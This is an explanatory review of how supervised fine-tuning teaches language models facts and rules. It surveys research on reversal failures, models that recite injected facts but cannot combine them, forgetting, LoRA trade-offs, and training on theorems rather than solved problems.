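# Why supervised fine-tuning can teach a language model answers without usable knowledge

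## What it means to store, recall and use a fact

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of an existing language model on prompts paired with the responses it should give. Developers use it to turn a model that continues text into one that follows instructions, to adapt a model to a field such as medicine, and sometimes to teach it new facts. A model taught facts this way often answers the questions it trained on but fails when someone words the question differently, asks it backwards, or asks something that depends on the fact. SFT can also leave a model unable to produce facts it produced before. Researchers have studied both failures mostly in small open models, with roughly 0.4 to 8 billion adjustable numbers (parameters, or weights), and mostly with invented or obscure facts, so their figures do not carry over directly to much larger commercial models.

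### From pretraining to fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust its parameters, or weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, the leading models have upwards of a trillion parameters and train on tens of trillions of tokens. Nobody labels the facts in that text, but many documents mention that Jane Austen wrote *Persuasion*, and a model predicts those documents better if it assigns a high probability to "Austen" in the right places. Training therefore gradually stores the fact in the weights. The documents also word the fact in many ways, some naming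 the author first and others the book, and a set of single question-answer pairs lacks this variety.

SFT trains the model to predict the next token, as pretraining does, but on different data. Hugging Face's program *SFT Trainer* joins each prompt to its response and runs the model over the whole sequence. It then computes the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, which is high when the model gave the right token a low probability. When the data are split into prompts and responses, the program counts the loss only on the response tokens by default, but the user can turn this off.

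Suppose a novelist called Marta Oduya wrote a book called *The Glass Ferry*, and the training data contain the question "Who wrote *The Glass Ferry*?" with the answer "Marta Oduya". The model uses the question to predict each answer token. By default, however, only the predictions of "Marta" and "Oduya" enter the loss, so the pair doesn't directly train the model to predict the title.

Answer-only loss is a convention that nobody has shown to be the best choice. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets, varying the loss weights of prompt and response tokens. Answer-only loss never had the highest average score across five benchmarks. Weighting every token equally, as pretraining does, scored highest in only one of the 15 combinations of model and dataset.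 The benchmarks covered instruction following, conversation, reasoning and general knowledge, so it remains open whether another weighting would help a model use a newly taught fact.

### Layers and hidden states

A language model turns incoming tokens into output probabilities through a stack of layers, a few dozen at most in the small models. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, which is a vector, or long list of numbers. Each layer computes new states from the old ones and can draw on the states of earlier tokens, so the state at "Ferry" partway up the stack may carry information about the whole title, and about its author too if the weights supply it. The top layer's state at the last token before the answer determines the probabilities for the answer's first token.

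A hidden state can therefore contain information that never affects the output. Researchers look for such cases by patching, which means copying a hidden state into another place in the network and checking whether the answer changes.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning updates all the weights of the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes them and trains a small addition to each of the chosen weight matrices. Where the original model has a matrix W, the adapted model has

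W′ = W + γBA,

in which γ is a fixed scaling factor and B and A are two narrow matrices, the only part that training changes. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, and together they hold about 131,000 numbers, less than one per cent as many. The rank limits how much the addition can absorb. Thinking Machines found that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, and fell behind once the data outgrew the capacity of the added matrices.

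LoRA has a reputation for preserving what a model could already do, because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains an addition to them. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that, after instruction tuning, models trained with LoRA stayed closer to their pretrained behaviour than fully fine-tuned ones. But the model computes with the sum of the original weights and the addition, so a large enough addition can disturb anything the model could already do.

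Zheng, Warichet and colleagues (2026), in *Learning New Facts with QLoRA*, measured the trade-off between the two effects. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,938 questions about places from OpenStreetMap, replacing the real names with codes and computing the loss only on answer tokens. They then tested the model on reworded questions about the same facts and on five unrelated benchmarks. For each run, they used the checkpoint whose accuracy on the reworded questions was closest to 95%. At rank 8, the model answered 79% of these questions correctly and kept 97.5% of its original benchmark performance. At rank 32, it reached 95% accuracy but kept only 73% of that performance, and at rank 64 it kept 39%. Full fine-tuning also preserved most of the benchmark performance, with 76% accuracy and 97% retention.

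These runs used a variant of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at lower precision, which makes the comparison with full fine-tuning harder to interpret. A smaller experiment without that compression showed the same trend across ranks. If a model trained at low rank appears to forget little, this may be because it learned little.

### Five tests of one fact

Suppose the training data also contains a second pair, which gives Mombasa as Marta Oduya's birthplace. An experimenter can then use five kinds of prompt to test what the model has learned.

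| Test | Prompt | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained question | Who wrote *The Glass Ferry*? | Marta Oduya |
| Rewording | *The Glass Ferry* is a novel by | Marta Oduya |
| Reversal | Which novel did Marta Oduya write? | *The Glass Ferry* |
| Chaining question | Where was the author of *The Glass Ferry* born? | Mombasa |
| Multiple choice | Who wrote *The Glass Ferry*: Daniel Reyes, Marta Oduya, Ines Falk or Tomas Brandt? | Marta Oduya |

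A fact is stored if the model can produce it in at least one context, or if experimenters can recover it from the hidden states. This standard is easy to meet, since a right answer to the trained question is enough. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used a similar standard for models whose hidden states they could not inspect. They gave each model a Wikipedia passage that stopped just before the fact's final name or date, and asked it either to continue the text or to answer a question about it. They counted the fact as encoded if the model was right more than half the time on at least one task. The model had to answer without reasoning first, because it might otherwise work out the answer from other facts.

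Recall is producing a stored fact in reply to a direct request, with no answer options and no source text to copy from. The trained question, the rewording and the reversal all test recall, and a model can pass one and fail another. In an example from Calderon and colleagues, a model can say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but cannot say which band played its first gig there. They count a fact as known only if the model correctly answers four questions about it, two in each direction.

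The wording and layout of a request (its request form) can matter as much as its direction. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught a 410-million-parameter model the capitals of fictional countries, using only plain statements. The model completed nearly every capital correctly when prompted with "The capital of X is", but none when the same request was written as a list entry, "- Capital of X:". A claim that a model recalls a fact is incomplete unless it specifies the request form.

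How strictly answers are graded can also change the result. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models with 4 and 8 billion parameters that were trained on repeated statements of each fact scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient grading than under strict grading, because many of their answers were only approximately right.

Recognition means picking or ranking the right answer among given options. It is easier than recall because the prompt already contains the answer, and a blind guess among four options succeeds a quarter of the time. A model that has never seen the fact will also rate some options as likelier than others. Before any fine-tuning, the model in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues could produce only 2.4% of the coded place facts, but when given a right and a wrong answer, it favoured the right one in 58% of pairs, where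 chance would give 50%. Multiple-choice scores are therefore hard to interpret without such a baseline.

Using a fact means answering a question that requires it as a step. The chaining question never mentions Marta Oduya, so the model has to identify her as the book's author before it can get to Mombasa. Applying a fact in a practical decision also counts as use. For example, a model that helps a librarian shelve novels by the author's surname should put *The Glass Ferry* under O.

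A model may fail here for several reasons, such as not knowing the birthplace or being bad at two-step questions in general. A careful experimenter tests each fact separately and also gives both facts as text, along with the question, to a model that has not been fine-tuned on them. If that model answers correctly, it can combine the two facts when they are in the prompt.

### Two failures that look alike

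In the first kind of failure, a model can recite an injected fact (one it learned only through fine-tuning) but cannot use it. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) calls this the Knowing–Using Gap. In one example, the model learns from separate training pairs that IGFBP3 is a protein expressed in the embryo and that mecasermin is the drug that targets IGFBP3. It is then tested on which drug targets the proteins expressed in the embryo. Across 1,000 biomedical facts of this sort, a 7-billion-parameter model reproduced 99.6% of what it had learned but correctly answered only 12.4% of the questions that required combining facts.

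The other failure concerns facts the model learned in pretraining. It answers "Who wrote *Persuasion*?" correctly before fine-tuning, but not after being fine-tuned on something unrelated. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on medical exam questions and then tested it on general trivia. The share of answers that exactly matched the expected one fell from 65% to 44%. Accuracy barely changed when they tested a subset of the same facts with multiple-choice questions.

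Chen and colleagues then read 300 of the lost answers. In 77% of them the problem was format or wordiness, and a prompt with four worked examples recovered 90% of the 300. Much of this loss therefore came from how the model expressed its answers, which exact-match grading cannot distinguish from a failure of recall.

In both cases, the user sees a bad answer about a fact that another test shows the model to hold. The two cases need different remedies because their histories differ. Nobody has seen the model use the Oduya fact, so training has to connect it to more kinds of request. The Austen fact was available before, so training has to avoid disturbing it.

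One training run can cause both failures. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mixture of facts the models already knew and facts they did not. As the models learned the unknown facts, their accuracy on other known facts fell by about 15 percentage points. Accuracy held steady when the training data contained only known facts.

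Some wrong answers have simpler causes. The model may never have learned the fact, which is why Dai and colleagues first checked that their base models could answer no more than about 6% of a sample of the training questions. SFT may also fail to teach some of its own examples. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this incomplete learning in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*. They turned the training examples of ten datasets into multiple-choice questions, and models still failed 15.3% of them on average after training had converged.

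Erasure, in which fine-tuning removes a pretrained fact from the weights, is the hardest condition to establish, because a single right answer would prove that the fact is still stored, and an untried prompt might produce one however many others have failed. Even a collapse of recall across many facts can be temporary. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), a pretrained model learned facts about invented people without being shown its old facts again. Recall of the old facts collapsed when the model had learned almost none of the new ones, then recovered as it learned more of them. Since the old facts returned without retraining, they must still have been stored during the collapse. Recall later declined again, more slowly, and when the new facts were about products instead of people, recall of the old facts never recovered from the first collapse. Erasure therefore remains possible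 in both cases.

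## Facts that fine-tuned models can recite but not use

### Early reports

A model that recites a fact perfectly can fail when asked for it in reverse. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned language models on one-sentence descriptions of invented celebrities, such as one presenting Daphne Barrington as the director of *A Journey Through Time*. Models trained only on sentences that put the name first could not supply the name when the prompt began with the description.

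Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, repeated the test on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a commercial Google model released in 2024. Their 3,600 training examples covered two groups of celebrities. For one group, the name always came before the description. For the other, some examples put the name first and others put the description first. The researchers then gave the model a description from the name-first group and compared the probability it assigned to the right name with those it assigned to three wrong names picked at random.

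Before fine-tuning, the model did about as well as blind guessing. Fine-tuning taught it which names followed descriptions in the training data, and it then always preferred one of those names, whatever description it was given. The correct name was never among them, so its score fell close to zero.

A reversed question tests recall of a single fact, whereas a two-step question requires the model to combine that fact with another. Balesni and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on pairs of invented facts that appeared in separate documents, and found that the models could not combine them unless they wrote out the intermediate step. Researchers who edit single facts directly into a model's weights have met a similar problem. Dai and colleagues summarise results from the benchmarks MQuAKE and RippleEdits as showing that models recall the edited fact but fail to use it in multi-step answers.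 In their own measurements, described below, models sometimes do answer two-step questions about injected facts, at rates that depend heavily on how the experimenter trains and grades them.

In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested how well commercial models could learn facts through OpenAI's and Google's fine-tuning services. The facts came from news stories of September 2024, profiles of 25 invented people, changes to medical guidelines, and renamed functions from the Python library scikit-learn. The researchers trained the models on question-answer pairs for up to 30 epochs (passes through the training data). For each test, they report the best score across all the epochs they tried. The three OpenAI models scored as follows.

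| Test | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| News: trained question | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| News: rewording | 98% | 66% | 56% |
| Invented people: trained question | 100% | 99% | 91% |
| Invented people: rewording | 89% | 35% | 19% |
| Invented people: yes/no question on one fact, before and after fine-tuning | 38%, 45% | 63%, 54% | 57%, 61% |
| Invented people: comparison of two people, before and after fine-tuning | 37%, 30% | 35%, 29% | 34%, 39% |
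| Renamed function: trained question | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Renamed function: use in a line of code | 18% | 6% | 6% |
| Medical guideline: trained question | 96% | 60% | 72% |
| Medical guideline: decision about a patient | 54% | 36% | 30% |

GPT-4o mini handled reworded questions well, but the larger GPT-4o's score fell by 44 percentage points on the news questions and 72 on those about invented people. The reworded news questions also had a different system prompt and lacked the formatting of the training prompts, which may explain part of the drop on news.

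The derived questions were harder for every model. After learning that Zihipel weighs 189 pounds, a model had to say whether Zihipel weighs more than 150 pounds, or more than another person in the training data. The largest gain after fine-tuning was 7 points, by GPT-4o mini on the yes/no questions. With 150 questions in each set, sampling error alone could produce a gain of that size, and picking the best epoch raises the fine-tuned scores. Wu and colleagues write that no model improved on the comparisons, but GPT-4o gained 5 points in their results, which is too little to change the conclusion.

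The medical and coding questions are closer to what a customer would want from such a model. GPT-4o learned to answer that routine vaccination against the respiratory virus RSV now starts at 75 for adults without other illnesses. But when asked about a healthy woman of 72, it recommended the vaccine and cited the old threshold of 60. It also learned that the function chi2 had been renamed chi_squared, but wrote chi2_stat when it had to write a line of code.

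The models sometimes gave a trained answer to a question it didn't fit. One model learned that the temperature at the first pitch in Dodger Stadium on 8 September 2024 was 103 degrees, and gave the same figure for 8 September 2030. Across the three OpenAI models, only 4 to 10% of responses to such questions about future dates were acceptable.

Google's Gemini 1.5 models could not even recite the new facts. After 30 epochs, neither got more than 6% of the trained questions right, and many of their answers were refusals. Wu and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuning service was too weak to overcome the models' earlier training to decline questions about unknown people. Later work by Lampinen and colleagues supports this. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash with settings they chose themselves, and the training clearly changed which answers it preferred. The failure in FineTuneBench was therefore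 probably due to the service or to its default settings, of which Wu and colleagues had changed only the number of epochs.

### Joining two facts from a knowledge graph

FineTuneBench has few questions that need two facts, and nobody outside the companies knows how their services adjust the weights. Dai and colleagues used open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and thousands of two-fact questions. They drew the facts from two existing knowledge graphs (databases of entities and the relations between them), one covering biomedicine and the other academic research. They used a sample of about 50,000 relations from each.

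Each fact is a triple of head entity, relation and tail entity. The triple (MRE11, interacts with, ATRX) becomes a training question about which protein interacts with MRE11, with the answer ATRX. For a chaining question, the researchers follow two links. For example, the first link connects the female reproductive system to SLC12A6, a protein present there, and the second connects SLC12A6 to potassium chloride, a drug that targets it. Each link becomes a separate training pair, worded by a language model or a fixed template, but the training data excludes the question that spans both links.

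In the embryo example from the previous section, the model has to supply IGFBP3 itself before the fact about mecasermin is of any help.

Dai and colleagues tested six base models on 1,000 training questions from each graph to check that the models had not learned these facts in pretraining. The models correctly answered 3.8 to 4.9% of the biomedical questions and 5.0 to 6.0% of the academic ones, and the larger models did no better than the smaller ones. Some of these questions have several true answers. An embryo, for example, contains many proteins, so a model can name one of them and still get no credit.

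Two measures describe the distance between reciting and using. The accuracy gap is

ΔA = A_mem(T_max) − A_gen(T_max),

where A_mem is accuracy on the trained questions, A_gen is accuracy on the held-out questions that need those facts, and T_max is the last epoch. The time lag is

ΔT = T_gen − T_mem.

T_mem is the first epoch at which the model recites the injected facts. T_gen is the first of ten consecutive epochs at which it answers the held-out question correctly, with one test per epoch.

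Dai and colleagues first trained a fresh copy of a model for each question, using only the facts behind that question, for 30 epochs. They did this for 100 chaining questions with four open models, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, each with 1 to 3 billion parameters. With LoRA, every model memorised all the facts in about ten epochs, but answered only 30 to 33% of the chaining questions by the end of training. When a model did learn to answer reliably, it took about five or six epochs after memorisation.

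Full fine-tuning was much faster at memorising, needing only two or three epochs. It also raised the chaining accuracy of the Qwen models to 59% and 61%, but hardly changed that of the Llama models, which stayed at 30% and 32%.

The time lag is a rougher measure than the accuracy gap. It compares the average epoch at which runs memorised their facts with the average epoch at which they learned to answer the chaining question. Nearly all runs count towards the first average, but the second leaves out those that never learned to answer the question. A single success is also enough to count as memorisation, while the chaining answer has to hold for ten epochs.

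Even an accuracy of 30% may overstate the models' ability to chain facts. When the training data contain only two question-answer pairs, a model has only two trained answers to choose from, and the chaining question about the embryo begins almost exactly like the second training question, "Which drug targets the". A model could answer "mecasermin" because of this resemblance, without going through IGFBP3. Hundreds of similar questions in the training data would make that shortcut far less reliable.

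Results from training on 1,000 facts at once, again with LoRA, fit this suspicion.

| Model | Trained questions, biomedical | Chaining, biomedical | Trained questions, academic | Chaining, academic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 99.8% | 7.8% | 99.1% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 99.7% | 11.4% | 98.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 99.6% | 12.4% | 98.2% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 99.4% | 10.2% | 97.5% | 8.2% |
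| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 99.3% | 12.6% | 97.4% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 98.6% | 18.2% | 97.5% | 7.2% |

These scores are not directly comparable with the 30 to 61% from the smaller runs. Here the whole output had to match an accepted answer, while in the smaller runs an output counted as correct if it contained the answer or was part of it. The learning rate, batch size and number of epochs also differed. The drop between the two sets of runs therefore overstates the effect of having more facts to learn, by an unknown amount.

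Dai and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on sets of 10 to 10,000 facts, and it memorised at least 98% of each set. In the 10-fact run it answered two of five chaining questions correctly, too few questions to support any conclusion. With 100 facts or more, chaining accuracy stayed between 8 and 18% across the runs that varied data and model size. Adding more facts does not teach the model to combine them, because every training example still asks for only one fact.

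Larger models did somewhat better on the biomedical questions, where the Llama score rose from 10% at 1 billion parameters to 18% at 8 billion. On the academic questions, size made no consistent difference for Llama and added about two points for Qwen. The tested models cover a narrow range of sizes, so the trend may not hold for models a hundred times larger.

Longer training did not help much either. The two smaller Qwen models had memorised over 95% of the academic facts by epoch 16, but their chaining accuracy was still about 5% at epoch 50. The delayed success in some of the small runs therefore gives little reason to expect that longer training will be enough when a developer teaches many facts at once.

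### Questions that join facts only in appearance

Dai and colleagues also tested intersection questions, which are about what two facts have in common. The model learns separately that the protein ALB is a carrier for the drug Acitretin and for the drug Propiolactone. It also learns a distracting fact, that Acitretin can cause tinnitus. The test question is which protein is a carrier for both drugs.

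After training on 1,000 facts, the models correctly answered 77 to 87% of the biomedical intersection questions and 93 to 98% of the academic ones. In the small runs, they answered 85 to 94% correctly. Each of these questions combines two facts, as in chaining, but the models can often answer with only one. For example, a model asked which carrier Acitretin and Propiolactone share can answer correctly just by recalling that Acitretin's carrier is ALB. It needs the fact about Propiolactone only if one of the drugs has several carriers and it has to choose among them.

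In the embryo question, the same habit leads to the wrong answer, because the memorised reply to a question about the embryo is IGFBP3, which is a protein, not a drug. The high intersection scores are good evidence that a model can recall an injected fact when the wording changes, but not that it can combine two such facts. A benchmark that averaged the two kinds of question would greatly overstate the models' ability to combine facts.

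One result fits this account less well. With full fine-tuning, reliable answers to intersection questions came 6 to 12 epochs after memorisation, compared with at most 3 under LoRA. Such a long delay is surprising if the model only had to repeat a memorised answer, and Dai and colleagues do not explain it.

### The same facts in the prompt

A low chaining score might mean only that a model is poor at two-step questions. Dai and colleagues found that telling the models to write out two reasoning steps raised their scores, though none of the Qwen models they tested this way reached 40%. They did not run the more direct check of putting both facts in the prompt of a model that had not been trained on them. Lampinen and colleagues built their study around that comparison. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either by fine-tuning on it or by placing the training documents in the prompt,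 and then tested the same inferences.

The fine-tuned model had scored close to zero on reversals of the celebrity descriptions, but the model with the entire dataset in its prompt got nearly all of them right. The fine-tuned model's failure to find the names was therefore not due to an inability to relate a description to a person.

Other datasets used made-up words, so knowledge from pretraining could not help. One contained a hundred comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated in ten training examples with different opening phrases. The model then had to choose whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. It again did better with the data in its prompt than after fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin.

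For syllogisms, each of the 69 training examples gave two premises, for instance that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon. The test scored six possible statements about troff and yomp, of which "All troff are yomp" was correct. Fine-tuning brought the model above chance, but the prompt condition did much better. Both premises appeared in the same training example, which makes the task easier for fine-tuning than the separated facts in the experiments of Dai and colleagues. Word association may also explain some of the fine-tuned model's success, since a model that has seen "All X include Y" followed by "All Y include Z" may assign a high probability to "All X include Z" without using logic. The same association fails for most other forms of syllogism, for example when "all" becomes "some".

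All these tests measure recognition, because the model never had to write the answer. Lampinen and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to right and wrong continuations, without showing the options in the prompt. Scores near the ceiling would be harder to reach if the model had to produce the name unaided.

The advantage of putting the documents in the prompt also had limits. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, performance with the full dataset in the prompt fell considerably. Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a smaller version of the model, did worse on some tests, including syllogisms, with the documents in its prompt than after ordinary fine-tuning. A small model may therefore be poor at using information in its prompt, a skill the comparison depends on.

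Models do not always learn better from the prompt than from fine-tuning. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught models formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules, and tested whether the models gave higher probability to strings that obey the rules than to strings that break them. Fine-tuning worked better than examples in the prompt on new strings of the same kind as those in training, and the two did equally well on strings of a different kind. Results from the prompt also varied more between models. These findings do not contradict Lampinen and colleagues, because learning a pattern from many samples differs from learning a stated fact and reversing it.

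### Where fine-tuning does generalise

Isolated facts are the hardest case for fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues also built a dataset with a coherent structure. They took 110 real categories of animals and objects, with their properties and relations, and replaced all the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. In the resulting 2,200 short articles, for example, "gruds" stood for dogs, "abmes" for mammals and "rony" for warm-blooded. The wrong options in the test were true of something else in the dataset, so the model could not rule them out as unfamiliar.

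After ordinary fine-tuning on these articles, the model answered reversals above chance, so the reversal curse does not hold for every fact a model learns through fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts can help the model reach the answer. For example, if the training data state that birds include eagles, a separate sentence saying that eagles have wings makes the reversed statement, that eagles are a type of bird, more plausible. On this explanation, the model finds support for the conclusion in other facts rather than reversing the first one. An isolated fact, such as Marta Oduya's authorship of *The Glass Ferry*, would lack that support.

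The prompt condition still did better than fine-tuning on both reversals and syllogisms, even though the model saw only an eighth of the documents at a time. It had almost no advantage when the training data gave only a category's parent category and the test asked for everything that follows from that fact. Both methods mostly failed with so little information.

In a preliminary experiment on procedures, the model learned made-up rules for transforming mathematical expressions. It did about as well on combinations of rules it had never seen together as on new examples of familiar combinations. Fine-tuning apparently handled this form of composition, although when there were only a few examples, putting them in the prompt worked better. The task also differs from chaining because the model can tell from the expression which rules apply, without first recalling a missing entity.

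### Adding inferences to the training data

If a model can draw inferences from facts in its prompt, a developer can have it write out those inferences before training and then train on them. Lampinen and colleagues tried this in two ways. In the local version, a language model wrote rewordings and reversals of one sentence at a time. In the global version, it received the whole training set along with one document, and wrote out what followed from combining that document with the rest. The researchers added these texts to the original data and fine-tuned as before.

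The model fine-tuned on the enlarged data did about as well on the celebrity reversals as the model with everything in its prompt. It also improved on the simple comparisons, the syllogisms and most of the structured dataset, where it often outperformed the prompted model. Even rewordings of the trained facts became easier. Every kind of added text helped on the structured dataset, and the global version generally helped most. Questions about a category with only one known fact remained difficult.

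The local version contains the reversals by design, so a model that passes the reversal test after such training may have learned the reversed statement as another fact. This helps anyone who wants the right answer, but it doesn't show that the model has become better at reversing what it learns. A developer who uses this method has to anticipate the kinds of inference that users will need, or rely on a model to write out enough of them. The number of possible pairs also grows roughly with the square of the number of facts, so covering every pair in a large body of knowledge would take a very large amount of training text.

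Lampinen and colleagues also got better results when they split the enlarged documents into single sentences and trained on each one separately. They suggest that when a document states a fact and then rewords it, the model can predict the rewording from the sentence before it. The loss on the rewording is then already low, so training does little to store the fact in the weights in that form. When the rewording is a separate training example, the model can't use the earlier sentence to predict it. Splitting the original articles, without added text, sometimes made results worse.

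### When facts in the prompt are not enough

A model can still fail to solve a problem when its prompt contains all the facts. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,500 problems for *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, divided equally between multi-step questions from Wikidata, programming tasks and mathematics. The Wikidata questions combine two to six facts, such as who leads a government and where that person's spouse was born.

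The researchers broke each problem into the facts it requires and asked the model about each fact ten times. They counted a fact as unknown if the model's most common answer was not the right one. The model then attempted the full problem, reasoning step by step, once without help and once with the facts it didn't know in the prompt. To pass the strictest test, it had to give the right answer with reasoning that agreed with every required fact.

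On the Wikidata questions, several models improved greatly. Qwen-3 with 1.7 billion parameters went from 4.5 to 83.6%, the 8-billion-parameter version from 10.3 to 77.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini from 22.9 to 70.8%. Llama 3.2 hardly improved, going from 0.9 to 1.1% at 1 billion parameters, from 5.3 to 7.3% at 3 billion, and from 12.5 to 13.1% at 11 billion. Because the model families differ so widely, there is no single answer to whether small models can reason with new facts.

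Supplying the missing facts made little difference to most models in programming and mathematics, where the missing fact was often not the main obstacle. With the facts in its prompt, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini used all the required library functions correctly in 77% of the programming tasks, but only 41% of its programs both did this and worked.

Irrelevant facts in the prompt also lowered some models' scores. When the prompt held the missing facts for 500 Wikidata questions at once, the smallest Qwen-3 model's score fell from 83.6% to 22.2%, while GPT-4.1 mini's stayed at about 71%. For some models, then, putting everything they might need into the prompt works less well than the results with a few well-chosen facts suggest.

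Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the missing facts with LoRA, for four epochs. The smallest Qwen-3 model then scored 4.8% on the Wikidata questions, practically the same as with no new facts, compared with 83.6% when the facts were in the prompt. This difference measures the gap between storing and using facts only if the fine-tuned model had learned to recite them, which cannot be determined from a score on multi-step questions. Four epochs may have been too few, since the LoRA runs of Dai and colleagues needed about ten to memorise even a couple of facts, although at a tenth of the learning rate.

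The Llama results are more relevant to the chaining experiments, because Dai and colleagues used Llama 3.2 at 1 and 3 billion parameters. If those models cannot join facts in their context, their failure to join injected facts is weak evidence about fine-tuning. Differences between the two studies weaken this objection. Many of the facts that Feng and colleagues supplied contradicted what the models had learned in pretraining, so a model might fail by answering from outdated knowledge, and many of their questions had more than two steps. Dai and colleagues also found that copying a hidden state from one layer to another let the trained Llama models answer many chaining questions they had failed, which would be hard to explain if the models could not complete the second step.

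## Rules that models state correctly and apply wrongly

Unlike a fact such as a novelist's birthplace, a rule applies only under certain conditions, so a model that has learned a rule must also identify the cases it covers. When a model gets a case wrong, it may not have learned the rule. It may also have learned the rule but failed to use it, as when GPT-4o applied the old age threshold for the RSV vaccine after learning the new one. Or it may use the rule but misjudge whether the case meets the rule's condition. GPT-4o would have made this error if it had cited the new threshold and still recommended the vaccine to a woman too young for it.

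More training on the rule may help a model that lacks it, but a model that misjudges when the rule applies needs practice in telling cases apart. As with single facts, experimenters can try to distinguish these two problems by putting the rule in the prompt.

### Theorems learned from solved problems

Theorems are useful for studying this problem because their conditions are explicit. *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that SFT on solved problems makes a model infer rules from examples, which is harder than applying a stated rule. In a worked solution, the Pythagorean theorem usually appears as one step among several, often without any check that the triangle has a right angle. The model has to infer this condition from examples where it holds, and rarely sees one where it fails. Peng and colleagues think the model learns a shortcut instead, associating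 words such as "right triangle" with the theorem's name.

To look for the shortcut, they asked models whether the Pythagorean theorem applies to a triangle, varied the size of angle B, and subtracted the probability of "No" from the probability of "Yes". By their standard, the result should be positive only when B is 90 degrees. A second version of each question included the words "right angle" whatever the size of B. These words made the models more likely to answer "Yes", and in some cases the models favoured "Yes" when B was not 90 degrees.

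How much this proves depends on the exact wording of the question. The theorem applies to a triangle whose angle B is 60 degrees if one of the other angles is a right angle. A model that treats the words "right angle" as information about the triangle is therefore not necessarily making a mistake.

Another of their tests is harder to dismiss. It describes a circle with centre O and diameter AC, a point B on the circumference, and a line AP that touches the circle at A. The model has to judge which of several angles are right angles. Only OAP, between the radius and the tangent, and ABC, which stands on the diameter, are correct. The models often chose others, such as BAP. They seemed to connect the word "tangent" with 90 degrees without working out which two lines meet at that angle. SFT on solved problems made this mistake worse but did not introduce it, since models without that training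 also made it.

Peng and colleagues propose training on the theorems themselves. They used a language model to extract about 6,400 theorems and principles from the training problems of MATH, a collection of competition problems for school students, and 3,800 from GeoQA, a set of geometry questions with diagrams. Each entry contains a definition, the conditions, a general explanation, at least two examples and a counterexample that breaks a condition. In the entry on splitting a permutation into cycles, the counterexample is a mapping that sends both 1 and 2 to 2, so it is not a permutation. About 8,000 more entries each chain two to five theorems together.

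They then fine-tuned six models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with LoRA, either on the theorems or on the original problems and solutions.

| Model and test | Before this training | Solved problems | Theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion, on MATH | 30.6% | 23.4% | 39.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, on MATH | 40.4% | 35.6% | 45.2% |
| Mistral, 7 billion, on MATH | 40.6% | 44.4% | 55.0% |
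| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion, on GeoQA | 36.0% | 34.6% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion, on GeoQA | 49.5% | 38.8% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion, on GeoQA | 23.2% | 31.9% | 35.7% |

Theorem training beat training on solved problems in every row, by as much as 28 points for the larger Qwen model. The GeoQA gains are striking because the theorem data were text only, while the test questions need a diagram. Training on solved problems raised Mistral's score on MATH and Gemma's on GeoQA, so it was not always harmful. Theorem training left the smaller Qwen model's score unchanged, and it lowered Mistral's score on LiveBench, another mathematics benchmark, from 39.7% to 37.6%.

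A result on easier problems makes the explanation less certain. On GSM1K, a test of basic arithmetic, training on solved problems lowered the three text models' scores by 10 to 17 points, while theorem training raised them by one or two. Misjudged conditions are unlikely to have caused that drop, because word problems of this kind seldom involve a theorem whose conditions could fail. In the sample answers that Peng and colleagues print, the model trained on solved problems often writes much shorter solutions than the others. Theorem training may do better partly because it leaves the model's usual way of solving problems unchanged.

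The two kinds of training data also differ in ways other than their treatment of conditions, because the theorem entries contain longer explanations and their own worked examples, all written by a language model. A fairer test would remove only the conditions and counterexamples from these entries.

Not all the entries are correct, either. Peng and colleagues print one as an illustration that places a point D on side BC of a triangle and describes BD as the bisector of the angle at B. BD cannot bisect that angle because it runs along the side of the triangle. The formula that follows is correct only if AD bisects the angle at A. The entry assigns a property to the wrong line, which is the same mistake the method is supposed to correct.

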